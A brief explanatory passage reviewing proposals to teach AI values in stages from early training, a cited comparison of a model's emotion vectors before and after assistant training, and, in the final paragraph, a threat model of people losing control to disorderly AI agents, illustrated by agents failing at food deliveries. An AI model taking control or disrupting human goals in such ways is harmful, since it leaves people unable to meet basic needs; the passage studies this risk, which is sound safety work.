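He recommends teaching AI values in stages from the start of training, as parents do with children, so that each new ability develops within limits the system has already learned. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text first and teach it good behaviour later, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He also recommends making general AI more like animals, so that people can understand it better.

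Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and found that the emotion vectors responded in broadly similar ways, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Much of this response therefore seems to come from the first stage of training, as Minai would expect. But later training also made the model consistently less inclined towards harmful activities, so it changed more than the model's style. Minai reports no experiment testing whether teaching values from the start would work better.

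If general AI does remain a disorderly mixture, it would be less likely to take control, but its failures could still be dangerous. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption can be enough to stop them from achieving their goals. Suppose thousands of AI agents manage a country's food deliveries and often fail in ways that do not serve any plan. People might be unable to get food even though no agent had taken over.
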